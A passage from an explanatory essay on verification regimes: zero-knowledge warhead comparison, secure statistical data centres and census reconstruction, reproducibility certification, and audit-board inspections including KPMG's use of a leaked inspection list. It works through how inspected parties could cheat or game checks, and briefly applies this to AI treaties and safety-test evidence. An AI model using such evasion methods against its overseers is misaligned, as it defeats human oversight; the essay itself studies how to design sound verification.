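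*Random selection as a confidence building tool* discusses another remedy, choosing the inspector's equipment at random. If the host supplies ten identical units, for example, the inspector could pick one at random for the measurement and five others to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspector measures with it and a 50% chance that the inspector dismantles it. Rigging more units doesn't help the host. With two, the chance that the inspector measures with a rigged unit and dismantles only sound ones falls to about 9%. The method also protects the host, because the unit that measured the warhead never leaves the site. But it assumes that the inspector would recognise a rigged unit when dismantling it, and that nobody can swap the chosen unit before the measurement.

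The American observers at Sarov also could not enter the room where the device was. They sat elsewhere in the complex with a telephone line to the operators, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also phoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. These checks were good evidence of when the Russians had made the video, but not of what was inside the machine.

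### What a zero-knowledge proof does

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Such a proof shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers can use these proofs for mathematical statements, including some about AI models, but Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles.

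Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals.

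Suppose Bob finds 5,477 marbles in each bucket. He can be fairly sure that the bags held equal numbers, but he can't tell whether Alice added 60 marbles to 5,417 or 90 to 5,387. If the bags had held 60 and 50, she could have hidden the difference by making one pair of buckets unequal by ten. But this would work only if Bob left that pair uncounted, a 10% chance. If they repeated the procedure, she would have a 1% chance of escaping detection both times.

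### Preloaded detectors

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's fuller proposal, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), applies this to warheads. The inspector compares each object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors behind it. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the design. The protocol hides the image as follows:

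1. The two sides agree on a total, say 10,000 counts for each detector.
2. The host works out in private how many counts a genuine warhead would add to each detector, and preloads the detector with the rest. If a warhead would add 3,800 at one position, the preload there is 6,200.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind which object.
4. The host exposes the objects to the beam, and both sides check that it delivers the agreed number of neutrons.
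5. Both sides read the totals. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 10,000, which is what the beam would have produced with nothing in the way.

The totals are never exactly 10,000, because neutrons arrive at random. For counts of this kind, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical random error, is the square root of the expected number:

√10,000 = 100

Suppose the host has replaced some of the plutonium with another metal, and 4,300 neutrons now register at that position instead of 3,800. The total is 10,500, five standard deviations too high. A genuine warhead would be off by that much at a given detector less than once in a million measurements. A substitution that shifted the total by only 100 would be too small to distinguish from noise. The two sides would need a longer exposure to detect it. With an agreed total of one million, the same 1% shift would be 10,000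 counts and the noise only 1,000.

The noise in the counts must not reveal the secret either. If the host could put exactly 6,200 counts into the detector every time, only the other 3,800 would vary, and the totals would have a standard deviation of about 62. After enough measurements, an inspector could infer the 3,800 from that spread. But the host preloads the detectors with neutrons too, so the preload also varies randomly. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 6,200 + 3,800 = 10,000 however the total is divided, so the inspector learns nothing from the noise.

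A dishonest host could prepare a detector to match its fake warhead, with a preload of 5,700 instead of 6,200. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which detector to use with which warhead. With one reference warhead, one fake and a preload made for each, there is a 50% chance that the inspector mismatches them. The detector behind the reference warhead would then read about 9,500 and the one behind the fake about 10,500. The host would have a 3% chance of escaping detection in five such tests in a row.

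### Cubes in a box

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The researchers used glass tubes filled with a gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble large enough to photograph and count. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could bug or rig. High pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the researchers can reuse the tubes.

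The researchers arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood to stand in for a warhead. They put seven preloaded tubes behind the hood, exposed them to the beam for about four minutes, and added up the results of ten such runs. The agreed total was 1,191 bubbles per tube, so the random noise was at least 3%, compared with 1% in the example above.

When the hidden cubes matched the reference arrangement, the totals differed from 1,191 by no more than chance would explain. The researchers then tested four fakes. For the first three, they swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube, or took one away, and the detectors revealed each change beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence was much weaker for the fourth, in which they replaced one steel cube with aluminium. A genuine object would produce a result at least as unusual 1.3% of the time. They suggested using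 a tighter criterion or repeating the test to detect differences this small.

The experiment showed that the basic method works, but it used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's chance of cheating undetected when an inspector tests ten objects at once. The host's best strategy is to present nine fakes alongside the reference warhead, with nine preloads made to match the fakes. There is a 10% chance that the inspector assigns the one honest preload to the reference warhead, which makes everything appear genuine. If the inspector also misses 10% of mismatches, the host goes undetected 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The researchers thought that the risk of being caught might be enough to deter cheating, and repeating the test would increase that risk.

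### How mistakes could reveal the secret

Specialists from Sandia and Los Alamos, two American nuclear weapons laboratories, met in September 2014 to examine the proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, praise the inspector's last-minute choice and think it could be useful with other kinds of equipment. But they warn that the method protects secrets only when everything goes right. If a genuine warhead were slightly misaligned, its edges would show up in the detector readings. If the beam failed to turn on, the inspector would see the whole preload and could subtract it from 10,000 to get the secret image. An inspector would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but a rejection reveals part of the preload.

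Marleau and colleagues suggested mixing the counts from all the detectors before anyone reads them, so that inspectors cannot tell where a mismatch occurred, but they were not sure that this would hide everything. R&D World reported that Sandia later developed CONFIDANTE, a method that needs no preloaded detectors. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a different experiment, which puts a secret filter in the beam along with the object so that inspectors can measure only the two combined. Inspectors could still work out an upper limit on what the object contains, but a filter with 1–2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium would make that limit too high to be useful.

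Marleau and colleagues also note that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part in it. Bob cannot use a record of the marble game to persuade a friend, because he and Alice could have faked it. Two rival states might be satisfied to convince each other, but the rest of the world would still have to trust that they had not colluded.

### Is the reference warhead real?

None of these comparisons shows that the reference warhead is genuine. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects the host has declared could match the reference perfectly and still be empty containers. Someone has to establish by other means that the reference is genuine, and the panel saw no way to avoid this.

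The most promising idea is to take the reference warhead from a missile that the inspector chooses. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack has a strong reason to put real warheads on them. It might still plant a few dummies for inspectors to find, so the panel suggests choosing several missiles at random and checking that their warheads match. Even if half the missiles in a large field carried dummies, five random picks would all be dummies only about 3% of the time, and any mix of real warheads and dummies would show up as a mismatch. To fool the inspectors reliably, the state would have to disarm most of its missiles.

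This makes a false reference much less likely, but the inspectors would then have to keep track of the real one. The proposed protocol requires the reference to be present at every later comparison, which could mean guarding it with seals and cameras for years. The panel asked whether a test could compare today's warheads with a reference from the past instead, but left the question open.

### No treaty has used them yet

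No treaty appears to have used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge protocol to confirm that a warhead is real. The Trilateral Initiative came closest. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference paper on its legal framework, says the parties had negotiated a model inspection agreement by 2001, but the initiative ended the following year as politics changed in Washington and Moscow. The Sarov trial took place seven years later.

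Treaties have managed without these methods by limiting things that are easier to see, such as missiles. Missiles are hard to hide from satellites, and inspectors can count them without learning how their warheads work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked each other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements. The strongest of these verification systems had no known major failures.

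Baker thinks treaties on AI could rely on similar inspections of the specialised chips that developers use to train large models. But someone would first have to develop ways to inspect the chips without exposing the data on them. Baker also recommends starting with a limited inspection system, since all of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before inspections of their long-range ones.

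## Statistical agencies: secure research centres and certified results

Statistical agencies have let outsiders study confidential records since the 1980s, whereas warhead inspectors have mostly just rehearsed their methods. For example, an economist studying whether a tax cut led companies to hire more people needs individual tax returns, which the law keeps secret. The agency lets the economist analyse the returns in a controlled setting, and someone checks every result before the economist can take it out.

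This protects the people and companies in the data, but it makes the economist's work hard to check, since anyone who wants to repeat the calculation needs access too. France has tried to solve this by letting a third party rerun the calculation and certify the result.

### One researcher's route through a secure centre

Many agencies organise their rules under five headings, the "Five Safes", which British statisticians devised in the early 2000s. The UK Data Service's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* introduces them to people who work with confidential data. They amount to five questions:

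- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data?
- Safe people: will the researchers follow the rules?
- Safe settings: does the room or computer system prevent misuse?
- Safe data: how much could the records themselves reveal?
- Safe outputs: could the published results expose anyone?

In France, the economist would probably use the Secure Data Access Centre (CASD), which the national statistics institute created in 2010. Its director explains the procedure in Gadouche (2019), *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD), a Service for Datascience*. The economist first submits the project to the Comité du Secret Statistique, a committee that includes data producers and researchers' representatives. The committee considers whether the project is scientific research and whether the data are relevant. For tax records, the budget minister then decides. The department that produced the data must also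 agree.

The economist next goes to CASD's premises near Paris for training in confidentiality law and security, and leaves with a smart card that stores the economist's fingerprint. CASD sends a terminal called an SD-Box to the economist's university, which must keep it in a lockable room with the screen visible only to the user. The box connects to CASD's servers, where the data stay. The economist can run any analysis on the servers but can't print, copy text out or download a file.

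CASD also hires security firms to attack the system in four stages, according to CASD's *Certifications & Security*. In the first, the attackers know only the system's network address. In the last, they have an SD-Box, a smart card and a user account, and they try to get a file out as a dishonest researcher might.

The American equivalents, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, are secure rooms, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. The Census Bureau's own review of a project takes up to twelve weeks, according to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*. Researchers then need a background investigation, which includes fingerprints and an interview, and should allow at least three to four months for it. They swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality and may not use phones or the internet in the centers. Researchers can work remotely on some projects, but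 not on those that use tax data.

The American rooms are probably safer than the French boxes, because someone alone in a university office could photograph the screen of an SD-Box, while an American researcher would have to smuggle in a phone. But a photograph captures only one screen of data, and the French system spares researchers a lot of travel. In 2026 CASD announced visits to the sites that host its boxes, to check where the boxes are and whether anyone has tampered with them.

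Both countries let the agencies influence who looks at their data. American proposals must benefit the Census Bureau and support its ability to maintain public trust, a criterion vague enough that an official could use it to refuse an embarrassing project. An agency can also stop accepting applications. The SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide* (2026), the manual for the shared American application system, says that the national education statistics agency has done so. Once the research is done, CASD checks outputs only for confidentiality and never for quality, which is a useful safeguard because its checkers have no grounds to hold back a result that someone dislikes.

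### Why results need checking

Suppose the mean salary of 11 people is 50,000, and the mean salary of 10 of them is 48,000. The 11 people earn 550,000 in total and the 10 earn 480,000, so the eleventh earns 70,000. Neither average reveals a salary on its own, so a checker who saw them in separate tables might approve both.

Rounding does little to hide the eleventh salary. The Census Bureau requires researchers to round most results to four significant digits, which would leave each of these means accurate to within 5. The salary would still lie between 69,895 and 70,105.

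The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), a handbook for researchers, calls the person left over an "implicit sample". Researchers have to check for implicit samples within each request, between requests, and between their own results and other published data. According to the handbook, it can be "difficult if not impossible" to know everything anyone has already released from the same data.

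Checkers also apply rules to each cell of a table. CASD's *Confidentiality Rules* (2019) requires a cell about companies to include at least three of them. With only two, each company could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Some data sources have higher minimums, such as 11 for sole proprietors in certain tax data.

In one of CASD's examples, seven very small companies spend €300,000 on research, two small or medium-sized ones spend €800,000, and ten big ones spend €5.2 million. The researcher can't publish the €800,000 figure, which covers only two companies. If the total of €6.3 million appears elsewhere, anyone can work out the missing figure by subtracting the other two, so the researcher has to blank out a second figure as well, or combine the first two groups.

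At CASD, a cell also fails if one company accounts for more than 85% of its total. For example, a civil engineering sector has 389 companies, but one has 90% of the turnover. If the researcher published the sector's total, a reader who used it to estimate that company's turnover would be only about 11% too high. To prove that a table obeys this rule, researchers attach a control file with the largest company's share of each cell. CASD deletes the control file before it releases the table.

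Statistics about even a large group can reveal confidential information about its members if they all share the same trait. If all 13 patients in their twenties at a hospital had asthma, anyone who knew that a particular 25-year-old had been there would learn the diagnosis. The Census Bureau also checks words, and its handbook warns researchers not to leave code comments such as "Only a few observations were dropped here".

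Results that are harmless individually can reveal confidential data when combined, so the bureau also counts them. Its Disclosure Review Board must approve a release if it contains more than 5,000 estimates, or if the sample has fewer than 30 people or companies per estimate. Researchers can therefore release up to 100 estimates from a sample of 3,000 people before they need the board's approval.

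American researchers should allow six weeks to receive their results. *Output checking* (Bär, Kuin and Verkooijen, 2026) reports that the risk of errors rose at Statistics Netherlands because checking was largely manual, datasets grew more numerous and complex, and there were too few checkers. The agency now uses software that warns researchers about problems such as counts below 10 when they submit their results.

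### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The same kind of subtraction can reveal individuals' ages from a country's published census tables, even if the tables give only summary figures. Suppose two women and a man live on a block. The tables give a mean age of 40 and a median age of 35 for all three people, and a mean age of 50 for the women. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 100, so the man is 20. The median of 35 must be the younger woman's age, so the other woman is 65.

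The Census Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables, using computers to search for sets of residents that fitted the published figures. The rebuilt records had no names, so the staff matched them with commercial files that did. A match could reveal a named person's race and ethnicity from the census. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) says the test showed that more than 52 million people could be identified, about 17% of the population. The bureau estimated that an attacker with an accurate file of names could identify 179 million, or 58%.

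In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) disputes the larger figure, arguing that practically infinite reconstructions are possible and that each would attach different identities to the records. In the example above, if the median were missing, the women could be 40 and 60, or 45 and 55. A match with a name might then be luck, so a count of matches means little unless the reconstruction is unique or nearly so.

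This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply everywhere. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues report that an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. On those blocks, an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differ from their neighbours. This is their most worrying result, because an attacker could often be right about everyone else just by guessing the block's most common race.

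Only people with access to the real census records could check how often the matches were right. A bureau policy therefore allowed journal editors and referees reviewing the work to verify its calculations on the confidential data.

### Differential privacy

For the 2020 census the bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics in a way that puts a provable limit on what they reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person is missing from D′. A method M of producing statistics satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

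P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S),

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In other words, the published results would be almost as likely whether or not that person was in the data.

If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is in the data can then become at most 62% sure, even if they already know everyone else's records. Cell-size rules offer no such guarantee, because they depend on checkers foreseeing what information an attacker might combine.

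One person can change a simple count by at most 1. To protect such a count, an agency can add noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) whose standard deviation is √2/ε. With ε at 0.5, this is about 2.8, which is negligible for a city of 300,000 people but large for a block of 12.

The guarantee also weakens with each release, because the values of ε add up. Twenty counts of the same people, each released with an ε of 0.5, bring the total to 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the guarantee then offers almost no protection. An agency therefore has to decide which statistics most need to be accurate.

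Critics say the noise distorts figures used to determine political representation and federal funding. The bureau added no noise to the state totals used to allocate seats in Congress, but it did add noise to the more detailed data that states use to draw voting districts.

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned "noise infusion" immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the bureau's leaders read the ban to include swapping, an older method that exchanges the records of similar households. The department prefers "coarsening", which means publishing broader categories.

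The Census Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of its main annual household survey (Quinterno, *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, 2026). Its officials have confirmed that some datasets will disappear (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026). The Commerce Department says the order will maintain public confidence in the data (NPR, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find the coarser data unusable.

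There is a real choice between slightly wrong figures for small places and no figures. But the department overrode the bureau's specialists on a technical question without consulting the public, and an AI inspector inside a government department could be overridden in the same way.

### Penalties and breaches

Americans who wrongly disclose census records face up to five years in prison. The basic fine is $5,000, but other federal law may allow more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). A Census Bureau non-disclosure oath lists fines of up to $250,000. Researchers can also lose access to the data.

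There appears to be no public record of anyone going to prison for leaking data from an American research centre or CASD. This may be because the rules work or because leaks go unnoticed. Someone who worked out a salary by subtraction would leave no trace, and the 2010 census tables had been public for years before the Census Bureau found out how much they revealed.

Locked rooms and fingerprint readers do not protect confidential data from a government that changes the law. The best-known misuse of American census data was by the government itself. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau supplied detailed counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which helped the army to round them up. Congress suspended the confidentiality rules in 1942, and the following year the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington.

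### How cascad certifies a result

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an international study of chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19, using data held by the company Surgisphere. Independent reviewers tried to repeat the analysis, but Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, and the journal retracted the paper within two weeks. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, a conference paper on the French certification service, cites this as an example of what happens when nobody can check a result.

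Access to CASD's data is restricted for better reasons, but the effect on readers is similar. A journal reviewer who wanted to rerun an analysis there had to seek the committee's approval and travel to CASD to enrol, which could take months. Gadouche wrote in 2019 that, in practice, no reviewer had the time or resources to do this.

In April that year, CASD began a pilot with the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data (cascad), a non-profit organisation whose funders include the French National Centre for Scientific Research and several universities. The Comité du Secret Statistique, which approves research projects, also accredits the cascad employee who does the work. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* and an account by cascad's co-founder, Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, describe the steps:

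1. The author sends cascad the paper, the code, and a file that lists the datasets and the software versions.
2. CASD sets up a temporary virtual machine, separate from the one the author used, with the code and a copy of the same raw data. The reviewer has access only during the certification.
3. The reviewer recreates the author's software set-up and runs the code.
4. The reviewer compares every number in the paper's tables, and every curve and data point in its figures, with the new results.
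5. cascad sends the author a certificate. CASD closes the virtual machine and keeps an encrypted archive of the code and data for five years.

The code and the article also go into Zenodo, a public archive, unless the author opts out. The process should take no more than four weeks. cascad charges €500. CASD provides the virtual machine free for a project's first certification and charges €2,000 for each later one.

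The certificate attests that the code and the confidential data reproduce the paper's results. *Research Reproducibility with Confidential Data*, by Gadouche, Hurlin and colleagues, proposed a more ambitious early plan for a joint evaluation by a software specialist and an expert in the paper's field, with a top rating of "RRR".

CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, a modest number given that Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles in 91 journals that used CASD data. cascad has also checked about 80 papers for the journals of two economics associations, and many of those papers used data that anyone could share.

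### What the certificate is worth

Researchers often fail to reproduce results, so a certificate removes a common reason for doubt. Pérignon cites success rates of between 14% and 52% in economics and finance, with most failures caused by bugs and missing code, data or information. In one project, 168 teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad ran the teams' code on the raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time.

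The certificate does not show that the data or the method is sound. Suppose the economist studying the tax cut leaves out companies that went bankrupt, which makes the policy look better than it was. cascad's reviewer would run the same code, leave out the same companies and certify the same result. Pérignon says checking results is entirely distinct from judging a paper's scientific merit, which is the job of the journal's editors and reviewers.

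The certificate offers some protection against invented data, because CASD gets its records from the agencies that collected them, and researchers can read the source files but not change them. The certificate does not establish whether the companies told the tax office the truth.

The author chooses cascad and pays its fee, an arrangement that has made some financial auditors lenient. This is less of a worry here, because comparing two sets of numbers leaves the reviewer little room for judgement, and the archive would make it easier for someone else to repeat the test. But certification is voluntary, and an author whose results fail can fix the code and try again or say nothing, so readers can infer very little from a missing certificate. When cascad works for a journal, the author can't hide a failure, because cascad sends its report to the editor, who decides whether the paper has passed.

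cascad also benefits from the fact that the author doesn't control the data. CASD supplies them, and it has no stake in whether a particular paper is right. An AI developer usually controls both the claim and the evidence, so rerunning its analysis of its own safety tests would not show whether it had left out the worst ones.

### Certifying the original run

Rerunning an analysis can be slow, and it may be impossible if someone has deleted the data. Lack of access is an even more common problem. According to Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, the American Economic Association assessed 384 papers in 2025, and 62% of them used restricted data. Its team obtained private access for 45% of those but could not get the data for the other 130 or so.

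Vilhuber, the association's data editor, and his colleagues are developing TRACE (Transparency Certified), which certifies the original run instead of repeating it. The secure centre lists the files present before and after the run, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. The centre also records what software ran, whether the computer was isolated, and whether an output checker later removed confidential files. It then adds a cryptographic signature to the whole package.

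A reader can then confirm that the published tables are the ones the centre recorded, and that they didn't exist before the code ran. The record also includes details that existing certificates omit, such as whether the reviewer had help from the author or changed the code.

The signature means only that the centre followed its stated process. TRACE can't confirm that the package is complete or the analysis correct. A fresh rerun is better at finding missing files, because the code will usually crash without them. Readers also have to trust the organisation that signs, although for tests on AI models a secure chip could sign the record instead. Vilhuber says that partners at central banks are already building TRACE into their systems. In *Reproducibility with confidential data*, Guimarães says that Portugal's central bank wants researchers who use its confidential data to produce a reproducibility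 package automatically as they work.

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, relies more on openness. Researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine set it up with the National Health Service in 2020 to study COVID-19, using the records that family doctors keep on most people in England. Users write their code with dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records, which they never see. Staff check the results before release, and the platform publishes a log of all the code that has run.

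OpenSAFELY's log can reveal selective reporting that a cascad certificate would miss. If a team tries forty versions of an analysis and reports only the one with the most striking result, cascad could rerun that version and find nothing wrong, but a reader of the log could find the other thirty-nine. The reader still can't see the confidential records or repeat the calculation, and has to trust the platform to log everything. Signed records like those TRACE produces would help show that the published results came from the logged code.

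## Audit inspections and bank stress tests

Secure research centres can publish averages without identifying individuals, but financial regulators often can't rely on averages because the public wants to know which bank is weak or which accounting firm is careless. Regulators therefore have to decide how much of a confidential finding to publish, and when.

### Inspecting the auditors

American companies that sell shares to the public must hire an accounting firm to audit their accounts. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want to copy this board for AI auditors.

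The *2026 Inspection Procedures* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) describes how the board inspects audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. If they still think something is wrong after talking to the firm, they describe it on a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing before the board decides what to include in its report.

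The public part of the report lists the audits in which the firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence. It also covers lesser breaches, including breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The report identifies companies only as "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, and omits a company's industry if that would reveal its identity, so investors can learn that an audit was deficient but not which company was audited.

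A decent reason for not naming the company is that doing so could damage it over accounts that turn out to be correct. Inspectors see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings, but not the company's own books, so they usually can't tell whether the accounts are wrong.

The reports are also hard to use. Diana Glassman of the investment manager Federated Hermes called them "very noisy", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB Chair Jim Logothetis Addresses the Board's Credibility Problem*. Another participant wanted them to separate genuine errors from "paperwork issues".

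### Twelve months to fix a problem

Inspectors also examine a firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff, supervises audits and rewards partners. These findings matter more to most investors than a mistake at Issuer A, because a weak system can spoil any of the firm's audits. But the law requires the board to keep them secret at first. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) sets out what follows:

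1. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show that it has dealt with each criticism.
2. The board's staff assess its efforts and make a recommendation.
3. The board decides whether it is satisfied.
4. If it isn't, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator above the board, to review the decision.
5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the board publishes the criticism.

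In 2024 the board ruled on firms' responses to 101 inspection reports, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). For about 66% of the reports, it was satisfied with the firm's response to every criticism. For the other 34%, the firm had failed to address at least one criticism, so any unaddressed criticisms were due for publication.

The board took longer to publish such criticism of the biggest firms. It first did so for one of the "Big Four" in October 2011, when it released part of a May 2008 report on Deloitte. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* warned investors not to read too much into publication, because publication doesn't reflect anything the firm did after the 12-month remediation period ended.

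A criticism can stay secret even if the firm has not fixed the problem. The PCAOB may be satisfied if the firm has chosen suitable steps and is making "reasonable progress" on them. PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper on 34 firms, says that strong efforts can outweigh bad results in later inspections. The board is less likely to be satisfied if a firm repeats a remedy that has already failed or offers little more than promises. One firm held training for the partners who review other partners' audits, but only two of the seven attended.

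The rule is probably better at getting problems fixed than at informing investors. A firm would have less reason to hurry if it expected immediate publication whatever it did. But for at least a year, investors rely on audits from a firm whose controls the board has already found inadequate. The firm may tell its clients' audit committees (the directors who oversee the audit) about the secret findings, though the committees may have to ask.

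### The stolen inspection list

The board keeps secret which audits it will inspect, because a firm that knew could tidy up those and neglect the rest. In the mid-2010s KPMG, another of the Big Four, obtained the list.

KPMG had been doing badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the board, and he brought confidential inspection plans with him. Cynthia Holder, another board employee, also moved to KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, then passed her the confidential inspection lists for 2016 and 2017.

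In 2016 the lists arrived after KPMG had signed off some of the audits, but auditors at the time had 45 days after sign-off to complete their files. KPMG staff used that time to revisit the listed audits and improve the paperwork. The board inspected about 50 of KPMG's many hundreds of audits a year. With the lists, KPMG could make those 50 look good without improving the others, so the results would show almost nothing about its work as a whole.

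The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had heard about the list reported it within the firm. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed those involved. David Middendorf, who had been in charge of audit quality across the American firm, received a prison sentence of a year and a day. Wada received nine months and Holder eight. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered staff cheating on training exams.

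In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case that a government agency's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws, which undermined the legal basis of the convictions. An inspector may therefore need a specific law to protect its plans.

The board had good rules for protecting the data of the firms it inspected, but the leaked information was the board's own. The leak required no hacking or bribes. Inspectors and auditors have the same skills, and audit firms are the obvious place for an inspector to look for a new job.

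### The board in 2026

The audit firms that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects don't fund it, so they can't punish it for a harsh report by withholding money. Public companies are to pay $280.3 million of its $362.1 million budget for 2026 through a compulsory fee, and brokers and dealers another $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

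The SEC has power over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) because it approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board members. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC has removed four of the five members and made Demetrios Logothetis chair. Logothetis spent more than four decades in the audit profession and used to work at Ernst & Young. The PCAOB's 2026 budget was 9.4% lower than the previous year's, and the board expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff positions by the end of the year. In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

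Among the Big Four audits that the board examined, the share lacking enough evidence fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37% to 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on a Columbia Law School site, puts the odds that chance explains the firms' overall improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000.

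That calculation treats the two years' samples as comparable. But the board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate could also fall if it picked safer ones. Even with identical samples, the figures wouldn't show whether the auditors had improved or the inspectors had gone soft. The published rate is the product of two numbers:

published rate = share of audits that are deficient × share of deficient audits that the board reports

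Suppose 25% of the audits were deficient in 2024 and the board reported 80% of those, for a reported deficiency rate of 20%. That rate would fall to 8% if only 10% of the audits were deficient and the board still reported 80% of them, or if 25% were still deficient but the board reported only 32% of them.

The evidence needed to distinguish between these explanations is secret. A firm sees its draft report and has 30 days to ask the board to change it. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Outsiders don't see the draft, the firm's objections or what the board removed. The post on the Columbia site points to one clue, the reports' dates. All four reports had carried the same date the year before, but in 2026 the board dated two of them 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. That might mean some firms were contesting findings, though the post describes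 this as speculation.

The post also complained that the board had not explained the improvement. In October the board did publish a staff report, which found better audits across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). This makes favouritism towards the Big Four a less likely explanation, but the board's own report can't settle whether its inspections have become more lenient. A better check would be how often companies later have to correct their accounts. Corrections should become rarer if audits have really improved, but it may take years to find out.

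In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis also argues that the board infers too much about a firm's whole system from a "non-statistical sample" of audits, and should mainly inspect the system itself. He has a point, but the law keeps criticism of the system secret. Logothetis says he doesn't intend to move findings to less visible parts of the reports. Another PCAOB speech, *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, cautions that reviews of individual audits may have improved auditing most.

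### The American and European stress tests

Bank supervisors faced a more urgent version of the same choice in 2009. Investors knew that American banks had lost huge sums on mortgages, but not how much more each bank would lose. Supervisors could read the banks' confidential loan records but normally did not publish what they learned.

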